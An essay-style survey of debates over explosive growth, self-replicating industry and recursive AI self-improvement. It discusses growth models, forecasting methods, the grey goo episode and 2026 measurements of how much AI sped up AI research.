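Some past cases support this view. Jones notes that a robot car race in 2005 made self-driving look close, but more than twenty years later the change has still been gradual. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and their pay has gone up, because reading scans is only one part of the job.

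But a weak link in health care, such as the radiologist, doesn't limit steel production. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep the following tasks for decades: sitting with a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, teaching kindergarten, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Most of these count towards GDP, but factories that build factories need only the wiring and perhaps the deal. Production of machines and steel could therefore grow explosively while GDP grew much more slowly. Binder forecasts physical output and Jones and Tonetti forecast income, so both forecasts could be right.

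The industrial tasks to watch are maintenance, electrical work, construction in awkward places and repairs to the robots themselves. If machines take these over within a few years of matching people at office work, the weak-link model's reasoning will still hold, but it will have little relevance to an industrial explosion. If repairs still need people after twenty years, Binder's expectation that somebody will automate the last tasks before growth reaches the ceiling will look very optimistic.

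### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad approaches the question through AI research. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but disputes the rapid growth that is supposed to follow.

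He gives five reasons for doubt:

1. Sustained growth at such a rate is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
2. Good ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research bought more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after allowing for inflation.
3. One bottleneck can slow a whole process. If nine tenths of an algorithm becomes instant and the rest stays the same, the algorithm runs only ten times faster.
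4. Physics and resources set limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip plants cost billions of dollars.
5. Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains.

He also gives a good example of why rapid growth may not last. World population grew so fast in the mid-twentieth century that a famous 1960 model projected it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

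In support of the second reason, that research gets harder, Thorstad cites the finding by Bloom and colleagues that chip research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Over the same 43 years, at a doubling every two years, chip capacity rose about three-millionfold. If the power to do research had grown even roughly in line with capacity, it would have far outpaced the eighteenfold rise in difficulty. Human researchers did the work, and their numbers could not multiply that fast, but the number of AI researchers might. The second reason therefore depends on the fifth, that a great deal more computing yields only a little more ability.

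The fifth argument depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Thorstad's examples include Elo ratings, where a steady rise means exponential growth in the odds of winning. He fairly replies that anyone who prefers another scale should supply it. The number of transistors on the best chips grew 33-million-fold in fifty years, and few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This comparison is a reason for both sides to avoid speaking loosely of "doubling intelligence". It doesn't show that AI research will slow down, and direct measurements of how much AI speeds up that research are better evidence than chess ratings.

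The third reason is the weak-link argument again, with the same gap. A tenfold speed-up is large, and researchers would turn next to the remaining tenth.

Thorstad's objections are strongest against particular arguments for an explosion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models the speed of AI progress as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of further improvement. In one version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. This version requires that improvement get easier as the AI gets smarter, which Bostrom supports by supposing that AI had been doubling in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But the effort behind chips was far from constant, as the eighteenfold figure shows. The philosopher David Chalmers argues, no more convincingly, that a small edge in design ability leads to large gains. His example is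 Alan Turing, who designed a computer, whereas an average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made.

His paper therefore seriously weakens the case for superintelligence within hours or months, but it weakens the case for the industrial scenario much less. An economy run by machines no more intelligent than people would be consistent with everything Thorstad grants, and he sets aside weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration.

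### Adoption, saturation and demand

Some forecasts of slow growth leave out full automation. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and got 0.7 percentage points, and Jones and Tonetti present the two estimates together. Binder objects that a well-known estimate of this kind in effect assumed AI's abilities would stay at their 2023 level for ten years. By August 2026, he writes, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Acemoglu's figure is now best read as an estimate based on what AI seemed able to do when he made it.

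The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on what happens after a machine can do a job. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from building products and from the spread of those products through the economy, which is limited by how fast people and institutions change. They draw on the example of factory electrification, where replacing a steam engine with an electric motor brought owners little benefit, and the large gains came decades later, once they had rearranged the whole factory around electricity. In risky settings such as hospitals, caution slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of directing and checking AI, so they do not expect full automation within the period they consider.

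Firms also have to pay to adapt AI to their own tasks, and small firms have less work over which to spread that cost. *AI and Scale* (2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, models this for computer vision and projects that by 2035, 23 percent of American firms, which employ 60 percent of workers, will have automated vision tasks. That pace, for one well-understood kind of AI, is slower than enthusiasts expect but much faster than electrification.

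Binder answers that slow adoption would only postpone an explosion, and that a few years hardly matter when nobody knows whether capable AI will come in 2030 or 2050. He also thinks AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains. That comparison is plausible for new factories designed around machines from the start, but less so for an old hospital or a power grid whose owner needs a permit for every line.

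In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), Ioana Marinescu and Konrad Kording divide the economy into intelligence and physical production, which depend on each other. They argue that more intelligence helps a great deal at first and then less and less, because there is only so much physical work for it to improve. Their argument describes how the economy would approach the limit in the "all cognitive work" row of the table above. That limit holds as long as AI cannot expand physical production itself. Binder argues that it could do so with robots, so the disagreement is about whether AI that can do any office job could also operate a digger.

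Growth might be limited even if machines could do everything. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) accepts that AI could speed up growth dramatically for a time, but doubts that GDP could ever keep growing at 30 percent a year. One reason is that some models of sustained growth assume output rises exactly in proportion to capital. If the returns to capital diminish even slightly, growth from investment alone eventually fades. In Trammell and Korinek's case with a 5 percent share for resource owners, however, the economy grows by 20 percent a year as long as technology keeps improving a little, which suggests that the slowdown could be a long way off.

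The other part of the argument is that demand would run out. A pizzeria that keeps spending its profits on making more pizza will eventually make more than people want to eat. Even the very rich have limited time to consume things, and they already own more cars than they can drive. If the owners of machines spent everything on more machines, production would outrun what people wanted to buy and profits would collapse. This is persuasive as a limit on household spending but less so as a limit on industry, because governments are customers too. A state that fears its neighbour's drones can keep ordering its own long after its citizens have all the consumer goods they want.

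## The view that such scenarios are too speculative to guide action

Binder expects much faster growth than Jones and Tonetti do, but both sides think it is worth calculating an answer. A third group thinks nobody should base decisions on such calculations. Its members object that the scenario draws attention away from real problems, relies on one guess after another, lets enormous imagined stakes overrule common sense, and serves the interests of the people who promote it. Most of them don't claim that self-copying industry is impossible.

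### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, written during a debate over nanotechnology, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objected that many arguments about the future start with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that needs attention now, dropping the "if" along the way. One of his examples concerns post-scarcity. It says that if machines could build goods molecule by molecule within 20 to 50 years, society must prepare for global abundance and reorganise the economy. This argument calls for economic reform today on the basis of a machine that nobody has built.

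Nordmann thought that exponential charts made this slide easy. He quoted the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the minutes, similar progress might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. They didn't reach that speed by then, but in 2023 two American teams reported brain implants that turned paralysed patients' attempts to speak into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, somewhat under half the speed of conversation. The forecast was too early but less foolish than Nordmann made it sound.

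Nordmann also objected to Nick Bostrom's 2006 argument that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years, because assuming that they were impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as the opposite assumption. Nordmann replied that ignorance doesn't make two outcomes equally likely, and that whoever predicts a new technology should supply the evidence. His logic was right, but his reply is poor practical advice now that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

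The claim behind these examples is that ethical concern is scarce, so people shouldn't devote it to implausible futures. Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics*, a post on a physicist's blog, argues that worrying about something that may never happen leaves less concern for other problems. Nanotechnology's promoters agreed that concern was scarce. *Unbounding the Future*, a book that the Foresight Institute keeps online, warned against wasting limited concern on trivial or illusory problems, and concluded that someone had to work out which problems those were.

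That is also the best reply to Nordmann. Nobody can tell which futures to ignore without thinking about them first, and if ethicists waited for finished products, researchers would have no guidance while they could still change course. Severity matters as well as likelihood, so a 5 percent chance of a disaster can deserve more attention than a nuisance that is certain to happen. On this view, whether a topic is speculative matters less than whether attention to it does more good than attention to something else.

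In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published three online experiments on whether talk of distant dangers crowds out concern about present ones. The experiments had more than 10,000 American and British participants, according to the Zurich research initiative DIZH. Reading warnings that AI might wipe out humanity made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about harms that AI already causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this doesn't show how such warnings affect research funding or regulators' agendas. A small agency may struggle to investigate both kinds of danger, even if people can worry about both.

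Politics offers some evidence too. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, cleaning biased data might do little to reduce an extinction risk. But they found little support for the claim that one debate had deprived the other of attention.

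Nordmann did allow for reasonable extrapolations, and suggested identifying them by whether they underlie research that already has funding. Humanoid robots and AI that improves AI now pass this test, but most plans for terraforming still would not.

### Multiplying the steps

Long lists of necessary steps produce low probabilities. If each step independently has a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance that all of them happen is 17 percent for five steps and less than 3 percent for ten.

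The most thorough use of this method is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10 and 45 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that ten things must happen for AI to do most human work for under $25 an hour by that year. They estimated the probability of each step, assuming that the steps listed before it had succeeded.

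| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Companies build good, cheap robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% |
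| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers to put in their own numbers. If progress since 2023 had made the first three steps certain, which is a generous assumption, the total probability would rise only to about 10 percent, because the other seven steps are difficult by themselves. This result is useful because it shifts the argument from whether AI is clever enough to robots, chip plants, power stations and wars. The estimate only covers the period up to 2043. They think AGI is possible, and much more likely after that date.

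They admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and name two mistakes that could make the result misleading. The first is forgetting that success at one step makes the next more likely. Suppose physical work is equally likely to be easy or hard to automate, and each of five steps has a 95 percent chance of success if it is easy and a 45 percent chance if it is hard. Each step on its own has a 70 percent chance, but the chance that all five succeed is 40 percent, rather than the 17 percent obtained by multiplying the five 70 percent chances together. Once four steps have succeeded, there is about a 95 percent chance that the work is easy to automate, so the fifth step has a 93 percent chance.

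Nate Silver, an American election forecaster, seems to have made this mistake in August 2015. He gave Donald Trump at best a 50 percent chance at each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, and so about 2 percent overall. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump had passed four of the stages by the following March. A 50 percent chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25 percent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets put it at 75 percent, and he went on to win it.

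One famous failure doesn't discredit the method. Jeff Kaufman used it to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work, and he got a low number although he had wanted a high one. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he defends the method, arguing that a forecaster facing a large, uncertain question has little else to go on and that listing the steps guards against overoptimistic planning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also say that they allowed for links between steps. For example, they assumed that a world close to AGI would build chip plants much faster than today's world does.

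The other mistake is to overlook alternative routes. If two independent routes each have a 17 percent chance, the chance that at least one works is 31 percent. Self-copying industry could come from AI that improves itself or from AI that merely matches people and learns to run robots. But these routes share steps, such as capable robots and enough electricity, so treating them as independent would overstate their combined chance. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can easily push the estimate up by listing extra routes or down by listing extra steps.

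### Small chances of enormous stakes

Some people would act even if the multiplication gave a tiny probability, because so much is at stake. In 2007, Yudkowsky showed where this reasoning can lead with a problem he called Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's wager that even a slim chance of eternal happiness justifies belief in God.

In one version, an unarmed stranger asks for five dollars and promises to save a trillion lives by magic. Even if the chance that this is true is only one in a billion, the expected gain is a thousand lives, a billionth of a trillion, for five dollars. If the victim lowers the chance to one in a trillion, the stranger can promise a trillion trillion lives. Anyone who always decides by multiplying probability by stakes must pay, even though the only evidence is the stranger's word. Critics see the same trick in appeals to the vast populations that self-copying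 machines might support across the galaxy.

The usual reply is that the probabilities in this debate aren't tiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse claim a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than people within a decade. Even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4 percent is one chance in 250, and homeowners insure against fires that are less likely in any given year.

Not everyone accepts such numbers. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about the industrial explosion. The person who reposted it on a forum for effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money, put the chance of human extinction in the next ten years at about one in ten million. Multiplied by the eight billion people now alive, that chance comes to about 800 expected deaths, which justifies some modest spending. The argument becomes a mugging only when someone adds trillions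 of possible descendants to the total.

The reply works only for the outcomes whose probabilities were estimated. We can infer little about the chance of terraforming Mars from a 10 to 45 percent chance of AGI by 2043, because terraforming needs many more steps. The same forum user remarked that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. That criticism is largely fair, because Binder's doubling time applies to an economy in which machines already do all the work.

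### Who gains from the story

Many of the people who describe this future have a financial interest in it. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla develops humanoid robots, promises that robots will bring abundance. Warnings can also benefit AI companies. Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, has called talk of extinction a diversion by people who also invest heavily in these companies. Thorstad argued on his blog in 2024 that such talk lets companies look careful while they avoid pressure over the harms they already cause.

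Swoboda and colleagues doubt parts of this account. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains the rise better than fear of extinction does. Industries with something to hide have usually played down their dangers, as tobacco companies did. Many signatories of the best-known statement on extinction risk from AI were academics and others with nothing to sell.

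A motive doesn't make a claim false. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so a reader who judged arguments by motive would have to reject the paper's argument too. Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI, a company that aims to build AGI, when he put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 percent.

People's motives are still a good guide to which of their claims need checking. Readers have to take a robot maker's sales forecast largely on trust, but a critic who distrusts Binder can recalculate his doubling time, which comes from a table of what American industries buy from one another.

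### The grey goo episode

The best-known scare about self-replicating machines began with *Engines of Creation* (1986) by K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the word "nanotechnology". The book described tiny machines that could build copies of themselves. A machine that took a thousand seconds to make each copy would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours. Within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they had enough of the chemicals they needed, though Drexler said these would run out long before then. He warned that such replicators might spread too fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation". Nanotechnologists called this the "grey goo" problem.

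In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted the passage in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for *Wired*. Joy added that grey goo could result from a simple laboratory accident, and wanted scientists to give up some kinds of research. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) still used the essay as one of four readings to find out which arguments about AI safety persuade AI experts. By 2003 fear of grey goo had reached the Prince of Wales, whose remarks led to banner headlines about nanorobots turning the planet into goo, as a scientist recalled in *Physics World*.

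In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A factory the size of a desktop printer could hold its tiny machinery in place and work only on materials that people fed into it. This would be simpler and more efficient than a swarm of replicators, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult engineering that a runaway replicator requires. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler added that physics does not forbid runaway replication, but he worried more about what people would choose to build, especially weapons.

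Six weeks later, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), which called for immediate research into how nanoparticles affect health and the environment. Manufacturers were already putting the particles in sunscreen.

The grey goo scenario is a good example of Nordmann's point. By Drexler's account, it pushed more serious matters out of the debate and led other scientists, such as the chemist Richard Smalley, to deny that molecular machines could work. Drexler still thought he had been right to describe the danger, and mainly regretted the catchy name. He suggested that "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication" would have attracted less notice.

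But Phoenix and Drexler were also speculating when they answered the scare, since the desktop factory didn't exist either. They asked who would build a runaway replicator, what it would feed on and why anyone would want one, and their answers made the scenario much less plausible. The same questions are useful for judging the risk from ordinary industry. An industry that copies itself as a whole would stop growing if deliveries between its mines, smelters and robot plants stopped. Their argument is therefore a reason to think an accident is less likely, but it doesn't show that growth would be slow or that nobody would use the factories for war.

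### How to speculate carefully

The simplest lesson is that forecasts should be quoted with their conditions. Drexler's calculation that replicators would outweigh the Earth assumed that the chemicals would last, but the headlines left that out. Binder's yearly doubling likewise depends on full automation.

Judging such scenarios also involves distinguishing what is possible from what is likely. Nordmann separates what the laws of nature permit from what people can build. Incentives matter too, as the example of grey goo shows. Physics allowed it, but nobody knew how to make it or had much reason to try.

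Philosophers of technology disagree about what one may conclude from a speculative premise. Grunwald accepts speculation if those who engage in it make clear what kind of knowledge they have, but he wouldn't call the result applied ethics. Maslen (2015), in *Speculating about technology in ethics*, proposes that the more someone has to guess about a technology, the more theoretical the conclusions should remain. That rule works well for the constitution of a Martian colony, but it is too strict for nearer dangers, because a cheap precaution can make sense long before anyone knows the details. Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, puts more trust in sound forecasting methods.

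Forecasts should be given as ranges, even embarrassingly wide ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were 80 percent sure that AGI needs between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times the computing power of the human brain. The top of that range is a hundred million times the bottom. They could tell from its width that this was the step to study hardest.

Forecasters should also say beforehand what would change their minds. Someone who expects yearly doubling could name a date by which robots should be building most of the parts for new robots, and promise to lower the estimate if they aren't. A doubter could describe a factory that would count as a counterexample.

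How much people should do now depends partly on how much harm waiting would do. Some AI researchers argue that a dangerous machine would need a fully automated economy to support it, and that people could change course at many points before such an economy existed. This is fairly reassuring about factories, because a new mine or power station is easy to notice. It is less reassuring about decisions that institutions make slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been far riskier. A government can wait to design a tax on robot factories until somebody builds one, but it may need to agree much earlier on who has the authority to halt them.

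## Whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress

AI already does a good deal of the work of building its successors. Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on whether better systems speed up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In 2013 Yudkowsky called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking an AI system gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He had no good estimates of those returns. Researchers now have some, but they range from values that would produce runaway progress to values at which progress would fizzle out.

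### The equation for self-improvement

Recent models mostly begin with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technology in general:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

For AI research, A is efficiency, the amount of research AI can do with a given amount of computing. L is research labour, and δ sets the scale. As in Trammell and Korinek's models, λ (at most 1) measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. At β = 1, once A has doubled, the same researchers improve it each year by only half the percentage they did before.

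Once AI does all the research, L equals C × A, where C is the available computing power, or compute. Putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C is constant, the factors multiplying the power of A combine into a constant k, and the growth equation becomes dA/dt = k × A^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Successive doublings take longer if r is below 1, take the same time if r is 1, and get shorter if r is above 1, leading to a finite-time singularity.

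Even with r below 1, automation could greatly speed up progress. Ord points out that if AI merely ran research ten times as fast, it would deliver a decade of progress every year without changing the shape of the curve.

The equation describes efficiency, not intelligence. It models a company gaining more and more researchers of the same ability, which Ord calls a "labour explosion". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that, on this model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. That is hard to believe. The paper's model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount it does per unit of compute. Ord treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter, but this is right only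 if the AI researchers are good enough to begin with.

### When growth reaches infinity

Suppose growth follows some rule dA/dt = f(A). Raising A by a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up all these small times gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from the starting value of A to infinity

If the total is finite, the model has a finite-time singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The function f(A) must also stay positive as A increases, or growth stops.

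With f(A) = A² and a starting value of 1, the total is exactly 1. The total is infinite for f(A) = A, which gives ordinary exponential growth, and for f(A) = A × log A, which gives double exponential growth. Ord finds the rule A × log A plausible if A counts AI researchers and each of them becomes slightly more productive as their number grows. Yet squaring the logarithm, or replacing A × log A with A^1.001, makes the total finite and so produces a singularity. Measurements of AI progress are far too noisy to tell such rules apart.

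These equations leave out the generation time, which Ord's main theorem puts back in. Call the generation time of the nth cycle Tₙ and the gain it brings ΔAₙ. Growth then has a finite-time singularity if and only if two things are true:

- The cycle lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

If the cycle lengths add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish by any given date, and each adds a finite gain, so A is still finite. If the gains add up to a finite total, A never exceeds a fixed limit, however many cycles there are.

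Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for narrowly missing the other. Suppose the cycles last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each one multiplies A by 2^A. Starting at 1, A rises to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after just over two years it has 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. Now suppose the cycles shorten slightly faster, so that the nth lasts 1/n^1.01 years, and the nth cycle adds only 1/n to A. After fifty years A has risen by less than 70, but it becomes infinite a little over fifty years later.

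The length of each cycle greatly affects the speed of growth, even when growth never becomes infinite. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the breakdown of fission products. If the immediate neutrons alone had multiplied by 1.0006, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast with the same gain per cycle.

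*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar number for AI research, based on the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which progress gets harder. Below 1, the effect of an improvement fades from one cycle to the next. This threshold doesn't correspond to a particular level of ability. Companies that learn from one another could pass it together even if none would alone, so measurements from a single company might not show that it has been passed.

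### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion driven entirely by shorter cycles. Suppose chips double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those chips take over improving the chips. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. This scenario meets both of the theorem's conditions.

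Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because somebody still has to make the chips.

| Doublings completed | Speed | Month reached, no floor | Month reached, one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| 3 | 8 | 42 | 42 |
| 4 | 16 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| 6 | 64 | 47.25 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 47.95 | 51.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 47.99995 | 61.5 |
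| Infinitely many | infinite | 48 | never |

The floor makes no difference until the sixth doubling. From then on, speed grows exponentially, doubling every month and multiplying by 4,096 every year. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that chips could do roughly a million times more calculations per joule before reaching Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase a bit of information. If speed rose in step with energy efficiency, chips would reach that limit in month 61, about a year after the singularity would have occurred without the floor.

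A one-month floor is very optimistic for chips, though. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that getting new chip technology into existing factories and making enough chips with it takes many months, and that building new factories takes years. With a one-year floor, Solomonoff's explosion amounts to chips doubling in speed every year instead of every two years.

Software has shorter cycles. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and improving an already trained model takes much less time. Some cycles last only seconds, as when an AI system rewrites the software that connects it to its tools. But Ord expects the shortest cycles to run out of improvements quickly unless the model itself gets better.

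He thinks the most plausible course has four phases. At first, progress is exponential at a human pace. Its growth rate then rises as AI shortens the cycle. Once the cycle can't get any shorter, growth becomes a faster exponential, and finally it flattens out near some limit. This assumes that each cycle improves A by a fixed percentage. If each cycle added a fixed amount instead, growth in the third phase would be linear.

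### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input, rather than measuring r directly. When efficiency and research input both grow at steady rates, this ratio equals λ/β, so it is above 1 exactly when r is above 1.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* reports that the research group Epoch AI estimated between 0.8 and 3.5 doublings across several areas of AI software. After adjustments, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden arrived at 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table converts these ratios to values of r using a λ of 0.5, chosen only for illustration.

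| Efficiency doublings per doubling of input | r if λ = 0.5 | Tenth doubling, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (Davidson and Houlden, low) | 0.25 | 108 years |
| 0.8 (Epoch AI, low) | 0.88 | 2.2 years |
| 1.0 (threshold) | 1.00 | 1 year |
| 1.2 (Davidson and Houlden, central) | 1.08 | 7 months |
| 3.6 (Davidson and Houlden, high) | 1.36 | 38 days |

The central estimate is a mild acceleration, but the range runs from a near halt to an explosion within five years. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* gives only about even odds that the software loop would accelerate by itself. The odds rise to about 75 percent if AI also improves chip technology, where each doubling of research input has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing per dollar. They rise to 90 percent if robots also build the chip factories. These odds don't account for regulation or war.

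The software estimates have another weakness. They are based on years when AI companies both hired more researchers and bought far more chips, so it is hard to tell how much progress more researchers would have made without more chips.

### How much AI sped up AI research in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that better computer chips have long powered better tools for designing chips, and this feedback loop never led to runaway progress. But AI now does more of the work.

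METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best evidence on the effect. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

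Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a highly uncertain estimate. Scores for Anthropic's models on the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

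Even so, a twofold speed-up was more than some close observers expected. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Readers have to take part of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said publishing it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, but it also suits Anthropic's interests as a company that sells AI.

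Earlier, in July, METR (2026) had calculated how much the eightfold increase in code produced by Anthropic's researchers would raise their total output. If they had spent half their time coding before AI, and if code and other work combine in the way economists commonly assume, total output per researcher rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The calculation assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old, which is doubtful when machines write it.

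Anthropic also tries to measure how much of its research AI does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had its model Claude rate how far AI had automated each kind. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reported that Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

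The rise in six months is striking, even though Claude graded its own work. But the share of tasks doesn't measure how much faster research went. If the 26 percent had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, research would have gone only 1.35 times as fast. Most of a twofold speed-up would have to come from the work people and AI do together.

AI is also much better at some parts of research than others. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models for METR on tasks relevant to AI research, and the models did less well on those that call for judgment. When the models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models learn coding and mathematics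 quickly because a computer can check the answers, but it can't check a choice of research direction in the same way.

Ord warns that efficiency could in principle rise sharply while performance levelled off on tasks without clear answers. AI would then finish the checkable parts of research very quickly but depend on people to decide what to do next.

None of the 2026 figures shows whether r is above 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the pace of research takes four times as much effective labour, and AI could provide that increase once without ever doubling the pace again. New methods can also produce a burst of progress without any feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI ability, but the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

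### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

A company can make as many copies of an AI researcher as it has the chips to run, but the researchers also need chips to test their ideas, because testing involves training models. If a million AI researchers shared the chips that used to serve a thousand people, they would spend most of their time waiting, and running them would take up some of those chips. The standard equation includes the compute used to run the researchers but leaves out the compute they need for experiments.

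In Jones and Tonetti's terms, experiments are a weak link. Suppose that labour and experiments each make up half the cost of research, that AI makes labour unlimited, and that compute grows no faster than before. The weak-link formula caps the speed-up at 1.35 times if the elasticity of substitution between labour and experiments is 0.3, but at eight times if it is 0.75. The same shortage of chips could therefore stop an explosion almost at once or allow a very large speed-up, depending on how easily labour can replace experiments.

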